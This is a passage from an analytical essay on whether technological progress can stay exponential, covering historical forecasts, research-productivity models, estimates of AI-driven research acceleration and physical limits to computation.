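He then extended the curve himself. It bent upwards even on a logarithmic speed scale, so he concluded that it would become vertical and that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He admitted that he had no idea how this would happen, but since the curve required it, he expected a major scientific breakthrough within a few years, perhaps a new space drive.

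Stine used the envelope as evidence that the next technology must exist. A plain exponential forecast would also have failed, though later. The top speed of crewed craft rose about 25-fold between 1947, when Chuck Yeager broke the sound barrier, and 1961, when Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached the speed of light around 2007. The crew of Apollo 10 reached 39,897 km/h in 1969, about 1.5 times Gagarin's speed, and nobody has gone much faster since.

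Chemical rockets are poorly suited to sustaining exponential growth in speed. A rocket's final speed is its exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of its fuelled mass divided by its empty mass. With an exhaust speed of 4.5 km per second, reaching 9 km per second takes a mass ratio of 7.4, and reaching 18 takes a ratio of 55. Doubling the speed squares the ratio. A nuclear rocket could roughly double the exhaust speed, and American engineers tested several on the ground, but the government cancelled the programme in 1973. As with jets, one technology reached its physical limits and nobody funded the next. Even a perfect series of replacements could never have passed the speed of light, a limit Stine ignored in his extrapolation.

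Stine thought forecasters were habitually too cautious, and in 1961 he had good reasons to. The engineer F. H. Clauser held the same view in a 1967 passage, *Conservatives*. He wrote that people who checked old forecasts of aircraft speed and size always found that the experts had imagined some natural barrier that would flatten the curve. Within ten years, both the crewed speed record and the airspeed record had flattened. Clauser could not have used the experts' past errors to predict when a barrier would be real.

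Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, a message to the Extropians, gives the forecast of infinite speed as an example of naive extrapolation, though Sullivan also found many of the ideas behind the singularity in Stine's essay. A later slide by George Whitesides, then head of the spaceflight company Virgin Galactic, shows that vehicles would reach the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold increases in speed resumed. Kevin Kelly reproduces the slide in The Technium's *Plateau of Progress* and bets against this happening.

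### Accelerators and the price of a larger ring

Accelerator energies fell below Holton's line even though physicists wanted to stay on it. His chart is of a type now called a Livingston chart. Physicists introduced new accelerator designs every few years from the 1930s to the 1960s, ending with colliders. The Large Hadron Collider still uses the synchrotron principle, which dates from the 1940s.

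Progress since then has been slow. The Tevatron accelerated protons to 900,000 MeV in 1986, and the Large Hadron Collider reached 6.8 million MeV in 2022. Beam energy therefore rose about 7.6-fold in 36 years, doubling every 12 years, compared with every year and a half on Holton's line.

The reasons are both physical and financial. Magnets bend the protons around the ring, and the maximum proton energy is proportional to the strength of the magnets times the radius of the ring. The present ring is 27 km around, so reaching ten times the energy with the same magnets would need a ring of 270 km.

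No law of physics forbids building a larger particle collider. The United States began building one in Texas, the Superconducting Super Collider, whose 87 km ring would have given protons about three times the energy that colliders give them today. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after spending about $2 billion. The limit was how much governments would pay, but physics was the reason the next step was so expensive.

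Plasma accelerators may be a cheaper successor to conventional ones. They push particles along waves in a hot gas and can give electrons about 10,000 MeV in less than a metre, which is still hundreds of times below the record for protons. The technology might restart the chain of S-curves, but it has not reached the frontier on time despite interest and ample theoretical room for improvement.

### Studies of many technologies

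Three famous histories are too few to show what usually happens. In 2005 the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory and printers. They found that the technologies improved in irregular steps, with long periods of no improvement followed by sudden jumps, rather than along the single S-curve that the standard theory predicted. Rival technologies sometimes overtook each other several times, or never, whereas the theory said that a new technology would start below the old one and overtake it once.

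In later work, Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps stopped improving and lost the lead to arc-discharge lamps. Almost 20 years later, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. A forecaster who mistook the plateau for a limit would have been wrong, even though no new technology had arrived.

The team then built a model from these steps and waits in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012). They tested it on 25 technologies in six markets and found that it predicted better than logistic, Gompertz, Bass and exponential curves. Moore's law didn't hold in general, or even for all the technologies within one market.

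Their results on timing bear on Kurzweil's claim that replacements come sooner. More recent technologies did improve faster. But technologies that entered a market later, or had already taken many steps, tended to have shorter waits between steps and smaller steps. As the number of competing technologies rose, the steps got smaller and the waits got longer. So intervals do shorten in some markets, but smaller gains can cancel out the benefit.

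The most systematic test of forecasting rules gives more support to steady exponentials. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each past date, they fitted six rules to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with what happened next.

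Wright's law did best. It makes cost depend on x, the total number of units ever produced:

cost = Cx^(−w)

where C and w are positive constants. Close behind came a general form of Moore's law, in which cost simply falls exponentially with time t at a rate m. The two rules perform almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially too. If x grows at a rate b, then t = (1/b) ln x plus a constant. Putting this into exp(−mt) gives a multiple of x^(−m/b), which is Wright's law with w = m/b. In the data, w was indeed close to m/b.

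Moore's law and Wright's law differ greatly once production stops growing. Suppose cost follows Wright's law, falling by 20% each time total production doubles, and a factory makes the same number of units every year. Cost falls to half its level at the end of the first year by year 8.6, to a quarter by year 74, and to an eighth by about year 640. Under Moore's law, the halvings would be equally spaced. Under Wright's law, cost can still fall without limit, but far more slowly than exponentially. Progress could therefore slow in a market that has stopped growing, even if engineers never hit a physical barrier.

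Errors also grew as forecasts extended further into the future. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. If the uncertainty is that large after 21 years, we can hardly use the method to settle what happens after a hundred.

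### Which records people plot

Nagy and colleagues' 62 technologies were all the cases they could find with at least ten unbroken years of data on the same kind of unit. Technologies that failed early, or changed so much that their units were no longer comparable, were unlikely to qualify. The rule was sensible for comparing forecasts, but it makes the collection a poor guide to how often progress stops.

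The problem is worse for famous charts, because people rarely publish a chart of something that stopped improving. People can also choose the measure with hindsight. Calculations per dollar is a natural measure for computers now, partly because it applies to both mechanical calculators and microchips. The size of a vacuum tube or the speed of a relay couldn't be used to compare all five technologies.

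Rocketry can look like a continuing chain of S-curves or a technology that has plateaued, depending on whether we measure cost or speed. The top speed of crewed rockets has barely changed since 1969, but the cost of reaching orbit has fallen. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study, found that launch costs follow Wright's law closely and that progress has sped up since 2010. In its central scenario, the average cost of launching a kilogram falls from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040.

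One way to avoid hindsight bias is to check predictions made before the results were known. In his 1961 essay, Stine named several curves besides speed that he expected to become vertical before 2000. Four of them are fairly easy to check: life expectancy, population, the energy one person controls, and the number of circuits in a computer.

Of these five, only the number of circuits kept growing exponentially for the next half-century. American life expectancy rose from about 70 years to about 79, though Stine had expected people born after 2000 to live forever. The growth rate of the world's population peaked two years after he wrote. He also expected one person to control as much energy as the sun by 1981, but energy use per person worldwide hasn't doubled since the mid-1960s. Five curves are a tiny sample, and Stine picked them because they were rising fast. Still, one in five is a more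 realistic success rate than today's best charts would suggest.

Kelly points out that most of the curves that kept doubling belong to technologies based on information, while transport and batteries improve much more slowly. He offers this as a reason why computing was the exception. Kurzweil now limits his law to information technologies for a similar reason. The data from the 62 technologies support a weaker version of this claim, since information technologies improved faster than the others but followed the same kinds of curve.

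The restriction may be right, but growth has slowed sharply in at least one measure of information technology. In Nordhaus's data, the median number of cycles a computer completes per second rose from 182 million in the 1990s to 1.8 billion in 2000–2006. Two more decades at that pace would have taken it to hundreds of billions. Today's fastest desktop processors run at about 6 billion, because faster switching produces too much heat. Engineers put more processors on each chip instead, so calculations per dollar kept rising even though cycles per second barely increased.

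## What each new S-curve costs in research

Chipmakers doubled transistor density about every two years for decades, but they needed more and more researchers to do it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The time until the next S-curve is the amount of research it needs divided by the amount people do each year. The chain therefore slows down if the research needed grows faster than the research done each year, and speeds up if it grows more slowly.

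### Fixed, growing and shrinking research

Suppose each step multiplies the level by q and takes c times as much research as the one before, with c above 1. If the first step takes C researcher-years, the first n steps take

C(1 + c + c² + ... + c^(n−1)) = C(c^n − 1)/(c − 1)

After a few steps this total is nearly proportional to c^n, while the level is proportional to q^n. So

level ∝ (total research)^ρ, with ρ = ln q/ln c

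The exponent ρ, the return to research, is the number of times the level doubles when total research doubles. If each step doubles the level and takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, ρ is 1.71.

If the number of researchers never changes, total research rises in proportion to time and the level grows like t^ρ. For example, if there are ten researchers and the first step takes 100 researcher-years, then with q = 2 and c = 1.5 the first four steps take 10, 15, 22.5 and 34 years, and the level reaches 16 after 81 years. The level has no ceiling, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling towards zero.

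If research grows exponentially at a rate b, the level also grows exponentially, at the rate

g = b ln q/ln c

With 5% growth in the number of researchers, every interval in the same chain lasts 8.1 years and the level reaches 1,024 after 81 years. By then the number of researchers has grown from ten to 577. If hiring stops then, the next intervals last 10, 15 and 22.5 years, as they did for the original ten researchers.

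A shrinking research workforce puts a limit on technological growth. If the workforce of ten shrinks by 1% a year, it will do only 1,000 researcher-years of work in total. That is enough for four steps, so the technology level stops at 16 even though the fifth step is physically possible.

### When progress pays for more research

Better technology can also increase the amount of research, by making society richer or by doing some of the work. Suppose yearly research is proportional to the level raised to a power h. Each step then multiplies research by q^h and the cost of the next step by c, so each interval is

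s = c/q^h

times as long as the one before.

If q^h is below c, the intervals lengthen and the level grows as a power law, t^(ln q/ln s). If the two are equal, the intervals stay the same and growth is exponential. If q^h is above c (equivalently, hρ > 1), the intervals shrink by a constant ratio and the level reaches infinity at a finite date, unless steps have a minimum duration.

This table applies all the cases to the chain above, with q = 2 and c = 1.5.

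| Yearly research | First four intervals (years) | Level after 100 years | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10, 15, 22.5, 33.8 | 16 | Like t^1.7 |
| Grows 5% a year | 8.1, 8.1, 8.1, 8.1 | 4,096 | Exponential |
| Proportional to level^0.5 | 10, 10.6, 11.3, 11.9 | 256 | Like t^11.8 |
| Proportional to level^0.585 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1,024 | Exponential |
| Proportional to level | 10, 7.5, 5.6, 4.2 | Infinite at year 40 | Finite-time singularity |

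The technology is the same in every row, and only the supply of research differs.

Rising costs alone never limit technological growth here, because a patient society can always save up for the next step if one exists.

### New goods, more researchers and combined ideas

Economists arrived at chains of bounded curves by studying factories. Workers get better at making a product by making it, which economists call learning by doing. In Nancy Stokey's *Learning by Doing and the Introduction of New Goods* (1988) and Alwyn Young's *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing* (1993), learning about any one good is limited, so growth continues only if firms keep moving on to new ones.

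In Stokey's model, new goods require no spending on invention. Experience with today's goods makes better ones cheap enough to produce, and producers stop making the simplest ones. In Young's model, someone has to pay for each invention, and a new good at first costs more to make than the old ones. Invention is worthwhile only if learning will bring that cost down, and learning runs out without new inventions. In small markets, the low profits from invention limit growth. In large markets, inventions accumulate faster than workers can learn to make them, so extra spending on invention would do little to shorten the intervals between S-curves.

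Both models allow unlimited growth, but they do so by assuming an endless list of possible goods.

Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, asked how much research growth requires. In earlier models, such as Paul Romer's of 1990, a constant number of researchers produced exponential growth, and doubling their number doubled the growth rate. Jones pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen roughly fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, while economic growth had not sped up. His alternative, in the notation Forethought uses, is

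dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

With λ = 1, this is a smooth version of the chain with rising costs, and β equals ln c/ln q, or 1/ρ. If the number of researchers grows at a rate b, technology eventually grows at a rate λb/β. Exponential progress then depends on exponential growth in the number of researchers. That number can grow faster than the population for a long time as a country moves more of its workers into research, but not forever, because the share of workers in research can't exceed 100%.

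Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) offers a reason to expect no shortage of ideas. He treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders create new varieties by crossing existing ones. Four ideas make six pairs. If every pair yields a new idea, and each pair is counted only once, there are 10 ideas after one round, 49 after two and 1,180 after three. This growth is faster than exponential, and it would still be very fast if only a small share of pairs were useful.

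But someone has to test each pair of ideas. A laboratory that can test 100 pairs a year gains at most 100 ideas a year, however many pairs remain untested. Weitzman concluded that the limit to growth may be our capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, not the number of possible ideas. If combinations keep being useful, this answers Holton's worry about running out of islands, and the main constraint becomes the work of exploring those combinations.

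### How fast the cost has risen

Bloom, Jones and their co-authors set out to measure the research needed for growth. They calculate research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. For chips, they use the research spending of semiconductor companies and their equipment suppliers from 1971 to 2014.

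Density grew steadily over that period, by about 35% a year, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about once a decade. It fell by around 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. Bloom and colleagues calculated that it has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s for the American economy as a whole.

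Density doubled about 21 times while research rose 18-fold, so each doubling needed about 14% more research than the last. That makes c about 1.14 and the return to research about 5. If chipmakers had stopped adding researchers in 2014, the next ten doublings would have taken about 40 years instead of 20, assuming the research needed per doubling kept rising at the same rate.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3 for productivity across the whole economy, compared with 0.2 for chip density. Each doubling of productivity therefore takes more than eight times as much research as the one before. Ideas are getting harder to find in both cases, but research has had to increase far less with each doubling of chip density.

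The 6.8% decline in research productivity shows only that the next doubling takes more research than the last. A chain with c = 1.14 has no ceiling, even on a fixed budget. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) cites the decline as evidence that "we're running out of ideas", but that conclusion doesn't follow.

A better objection to the measurements is that Bloom and colleagues count percentage growth, so a team that adds the same absolute amount every year appears to get less productive. Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) argues that American productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If so, researchers may be no worse at adding to productivity than they used to be. They would still have to add ever larger amounts to keep growth exponential, so the conclusion about exponential growth still holds.

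Density is also a narrow measure of what chip research produces. The same companies reduced the power that chips use and designed new kinds of chip, so research productivity must have fallen by less than 18-fold. But it would not have fallen at all only if the value of this other work had grown enormously relative to the gains in density.

Crowding could explain some of the fall. If 18 times as many people partly duplicate one another's work, output per person drops even if ideas are no harder to find. Jones's λ accounts for this. But crowding alone can't explain why growth didn't speed up at all, unless the extra researchers contributed nothing.

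The choice of fields is harder to correct for. A technology that people have studied for decades may be far along its S-curve, where progress takes more research, while the easier discoveries are in fields too new to have a long record. The blog Nintil notes that Bloom and colleagues take steady progress in each measure as given and calculate how much research it took. It also mentions a follow-up by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund, who applied the method outside the United States and again found declining productivity. Their result makes it less likely that the decline is peculiar to American data, but it has the same weaknesses because it relies on the same method.

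Rising wages also make it harder for progress to lead to more research when the researchers are human. Wages rise with productivity, so a richer country can't simply use its extra income to hire more researchers. This keeps h low. But technical progress makes computers cheaper, and an AI system that does research gets cheaper with them.

### AI systems that do the research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research while the stock of computers stayed fixed. Better software would let the same computers run more AI researchers, who would improve the software further.

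Their toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, after which the computers can run two such researchers. Research is proportional to efficiency, so h = 1. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. The threshold between slowing down and speeding up is c = 2, where each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last. This corresponds to a return to research of 1.

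To find out which side of the threshold real software is on, Eth and Davidson compared past efficiency gains with the growth of research. Most of their estimates came from work by Epoch AI.

| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimising within constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from trial and error, per unit of data | 1.6 |
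| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The image-recognition figure, which they consider the most relevant of Epoch's estimates, could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is even rougher. It is based on a 28% annual improvement in efficiency and on growth in computing jobs and degrees, about 7% a year, which they used as a stand-in for growth in research.

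Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4, because several kinds of improvement multiply one another and because efficiency figures miss new capabilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power, which AI researchers on fixed hardware would not have. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they are judgements, and each is large enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

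Progress could be very fast even below the threshold. With a return of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software improves about 30-fold within a year. Above the threshold, the acceleration would end when software approached the best that fixed hardware can run. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that there is about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten years.

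### More copies or better ones

In these models, better software increases the number of AI researchers but not their ability. Putting this into Jones's equation raises the exponent of A from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β. Forethought points out that this would be an explosion of labour rather than intelligence.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to the standard model on the grounds that adding researchers can't make up for a lack of ability. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency determines how much work a computer can do on tasks that AI has mastered, and capability determines the share of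 research tasks AI can do at all.

Efficiency and capability are each useless without the other in the long run. If AI can do half the tasks, people still have to do the rest, and with the substitutability Tadepalli assumes, even unlimited computing power would raise research output only about sixfold. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold. If capability rises but efficiency doesn't, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration requires the return on both efficiency and capability to exceed 1.

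The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli drew random values for the uncertain inputs, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress did, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. So the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of about ten.

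Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a similar calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Their calculation goes around the loop as follows.

Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. This gives a return to research of about 1, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. A doubling also adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each doubling of efficiency to double research too, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents launched. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency multiplies research by only about 1.5, and if inputs don't grow in other ways, each doubling would take a third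 longer than the one before.

They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger. This conclusion depends heavily on which estimates are used. One estimate they cite has efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. If they used that figure and kept the others the same, each doubling would take only 1.4 times as much research as the last, and the loop would sustain itself. On the other hand, research inputs may be growing faster than they assumed, which would lower the estimated return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

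Some of the acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses a chip at 50% of its potential. AI can at most double the code's speed, after which further progress has to come from elsewhere. If AI is good at improving one part of the software but not another, growth follows a single S-curve within the larger chain, speeding up until the other part uses most of the computing time and then slowing.

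### Loops through the rest of the economy

Feedback can also run through other industries. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can sustain one together. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere produced a singularity within six years.

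That is a striking result from so little automation outside software. Steps probably have a minimum duration, so the simulation is better read as a forecast of very fast growth within a few years. The loops through the wider economy also involve building factories and power stations, and Cunningham and colleagues expect these loops to work more slowly than the software loop.

In a survey of economic models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate in nearly all the models. Automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone.

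Competing laboratories may also form a feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that when organisations share improvements, their combined progress can become self-amplifying even if none could achieve this alone. In the same model, rising research difficulty can later end the acceleration.

### Experiments and training time

AI researchers have to test their ideas on scarce computers. If an idea takes a day to think of and ten days of computing to test, infinitely fast thinkers would speed up research by only 10%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

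Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power experiments need. If efficiency doubles, the ten-day test takes five days. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. With plentiful AI labour, a laboratory could check every experiment for errors beforehand and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

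These are good reasons to think that fixed computing power would slow research without stopping it. But Eth and Davidson raise a problem with their own reply. As computing power grew, researchers could look for methods that worked only at the new scale, where nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. With fixed hardware, they would have no new scale to explore, so the research needed for each advance could grow faster than the historical data suggest.

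Nobody has a reliable estimate of how far extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how AI companies responded to changes in the prices of labour and computing. Their results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both of them. The group suggests giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power, which would be expensive but much more informative.

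Training also takes time, often months for the largest models. Eth and Davidson argue that companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten it. A 30-fold gain might go into a model that uses ten times as much effective computing and trains in a third of the time. This could shorten the intervals considerably, though each company would give up some capability for speed.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

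In October 2026, Google DeepMind published a safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model that assessed whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to iXBT's Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's working code, but the company found no significant speed-up in AI research from start to finish.

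People still did much of the work, which explains part of the gap. AI agents handled 11.9% of code changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April, and people had to correct or contribute to the rest. People also still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs failed. Tadepalli's model would predict this for a company that has automated much of its work but not the tasks that slow everything else down.

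The report also included an internal index of progress, based on 92 tests, which rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no acceleration or with a fairly large one. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. The finding of no significant speed-up was based partly on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

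Six weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview with the *Financial Times*. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he attributed the faster pace of development and recent performance gains to advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors.

Both accounts could be accurate. The interview came after the release of Neon, a newer Gemini model, and AI's contribution may have grown since the data in the October report. AI can also help researchers a lot without measurably steepening the overall trend, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The October figures are better evidence because they include a comparison with earlier progress, while the press accounts of the interview give no measurements.

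Neither account shows whether the loop could sustain itself, because Google was also putting more money in. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its planned 2026 investment in July from $190 billion to about $205 billion. While inputs are growing, exponential growth that depends on them can look identical to exponential growth that sustains itself. To tell the two apart, Google would have to measure the gains from using AI as researchers separately from the gains due to extra chips and staff.

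## Physical limits and the choice of what to measure

Research can produce new S-curves only while physical limits leave room for improvement. A technology's total performance is the amount of resources it uses multiplied by its performance per unit of resources. For total performance to grow exponentially forever, at least one of these factors would have to do the same.

### Resources grow at most as the cube of time

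Nothing travels faster than light. If a civilisation starts spreading from its home planet now, everything it has reached after t years lies within a distance ct, where c is the speed of light. The volume of that sphere is

V = (4/3)πc³t³

Sandberg uses this formula to show that growth based on resources can't stay exponential even with space travel. If matter and energy are spread fairly evenly through space, the supply grows at most in proportion to t³. Its yearly growth rate is then at most 3/t, which is 3% after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years.

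Exponential growth runs into this limit surprisingly soon. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures today, and that collecting the sun's whole output would multiply that by another billion. If energy use grew by 2% a year, we would need the sun's whole output after about 1,450 years. About 1,300 years after that, we would need the output of all 200 billion stars in the galaxy. Even at the speed of light, we could have reached only a few hundred million of them by then.

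Cubic growth is slow but has no ceiling. The actual supply may be limited, however, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If this continues, nothing that leaves Earth today can ever reach galaxies now more than about 16 billion light-years away.

In 2001 Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to fill the matter around it within a few centuries and then spread outwards at nearly the speed of light. By Sandberg's formula, Kurzweil's forecast implies that exponential growth in resources would end once that outward spread began. Kurzweil added that a very advanced civilisation might find shortcuts through space, such as wormholes. Nobody has observed one, and a few would not be enough, because exponential growth would need an exponentially growing number of new regions to exploit.

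### Memory and speed

Better use of the same matter could make up for slow growth in resources, at least for a while. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on how much information a region can hold. If a system has radius R and total energy E, the number of bits is at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. The energy includes the system's mass, through E = mc². One kilogram within a radius of one metre could hold about 3 × 10^43 bits. For comparison, NVIDIA lists 12 petabytes of memory, or about 10^17 bits, for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips.

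Bekenstein got the idea from black holes. If a small, light object could hold unlimited entropy, dropping it into a black hole would lower the total entropy of the universe, which he thought impossible. A limit on an object's entropy also limits how much information it can hold.

*The Bekenstein Bound* (Page, 2018) shows that the bound fails under many definitions of the system and its size. For example, it can fail when the energy counted includes a box's contents but not its walls. Size is hard to define because quantum particles have no sharp edges. Horacio Casini found definitions that make the bound provable, but *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) notes that they don't fully capture what Bekenstein had in mind. These problems matter little for computers, because the violations Page calculated under his own definitions occur when 2πRE/(ħc) is below about 0.0001, and the value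 for the kilogram above is about 2 × 10^43.

Quantum mechanics also limits speed. As Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, a system with energy E needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change into a clearly different state, so it can do at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't help, because each one then runs more slowly. The limit for one kilogram of matter is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, whereas the Rubin data centre does 2 × 10^21, using 4-bit numbers.

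Lloyd's computer would have to turn all its mass into energy and still control every part of it. He compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion at roughly a billion degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the sun's entire output. The memory would hold about 2 × 10^31 bits in one litre, almost a hundred billion times fewer than Bekenstein's formula allows, so the formula gives a very loose upper limit.

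Lloyd estimates that ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, could perform 10^40 operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that the limits are lower than his highest figure, by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing. But it lowers his figure for ordinary matter by a factor of ten at most.

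### Energy per calculation

Computers are much closer to their energy limits. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least

k_B T ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

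Forethought assumes about ten erasures for each operation on 8-bit numbers, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. The Rubin data centre performs about 7 × 10^12 operations per joule.

Today's chip technology will probably reach its own limit much sooner. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates this limit for CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all processors, by adding up the least energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leaking current. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, but it is very uncertain. For the transistors alone, the highest figure is more than 3,000 times the lowest.

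| Limit | Ceiling | Rubin data centre | Ceiling ÷ present | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bekenstein | 3 × 10^43 bits | 10^17 bits | 3 × 10^26 | 1 kg, radius 1 m |
| Lloyd, all mass as energy | 5 × 10^50 per second | 2 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^29 | 1 kg, perfect control |
| Lloyd, ordinary matter | 10^40 per second | 2 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^18 | 1 kg, one bit per nucleus |
| Landauer | 3 × 10^19 per joule | 7 × 10^12 | 4 million | Room temperature, ten erasures per operation |
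| CMOS | 4.7 × 10^15 per joule | 2 × 10^13 | 235 | No reversible circuits |

The memory and speed ceilings are for a single kilogram, so the gap between them and a kilogram of present hardware is larger still. (On the other hand, each 4-bit calculation takes many of Lloyd's elementary operations.)

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy efficient each year. At that rate, chips would reach the CMOS ceiling in about 16 years and Landauer's limit in about 45.

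Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so there may be a way around it. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation with reversible operations, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. Engineers have built circuits of this kind, but Ho and colleagues left them out because they would require a major redesign of chips. Even a reversible computer has to erase some bits to correct its errors. Cooling a computer lowers the limit, but on Earth the refrigerator would use up the energy saved.

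### How much room is left

Supporters of continued growth can reply that most of these ceilings are very high. Kurzweil estimated that a human brain does 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and that 10 billion brains together do 2 × 10^26. If each calculation is one 8-bit operation, a computer at Landauer's limit could match all 10 billion brains using 7 megawatts, less than a tenth of the Rubin data centre's power.

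But Kurzweil's longer forecasts use up even this much room. In 2001 he predicted that by 2099 machine intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times as powerful as all human thinking. That would require at least 2 × 10^50 calculations per second. At Landauer's limit, this would take about 17,000 times the sun's power output. His forecast therefore requires reversible computing to work extremely well within this century.

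In a 2025 note, Forethought estimates that AI's "effective compute" has room to grow by about 23 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) using energy captured on Earth, or 32 using all the sun's energy. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra computing power.

- Software contributes about 12. Forethought assumed that a future model would need 10^29 operations of training, against 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning, which leaves five orders of magnitude. It added between four and ten more because human brains and education are far from ideal.
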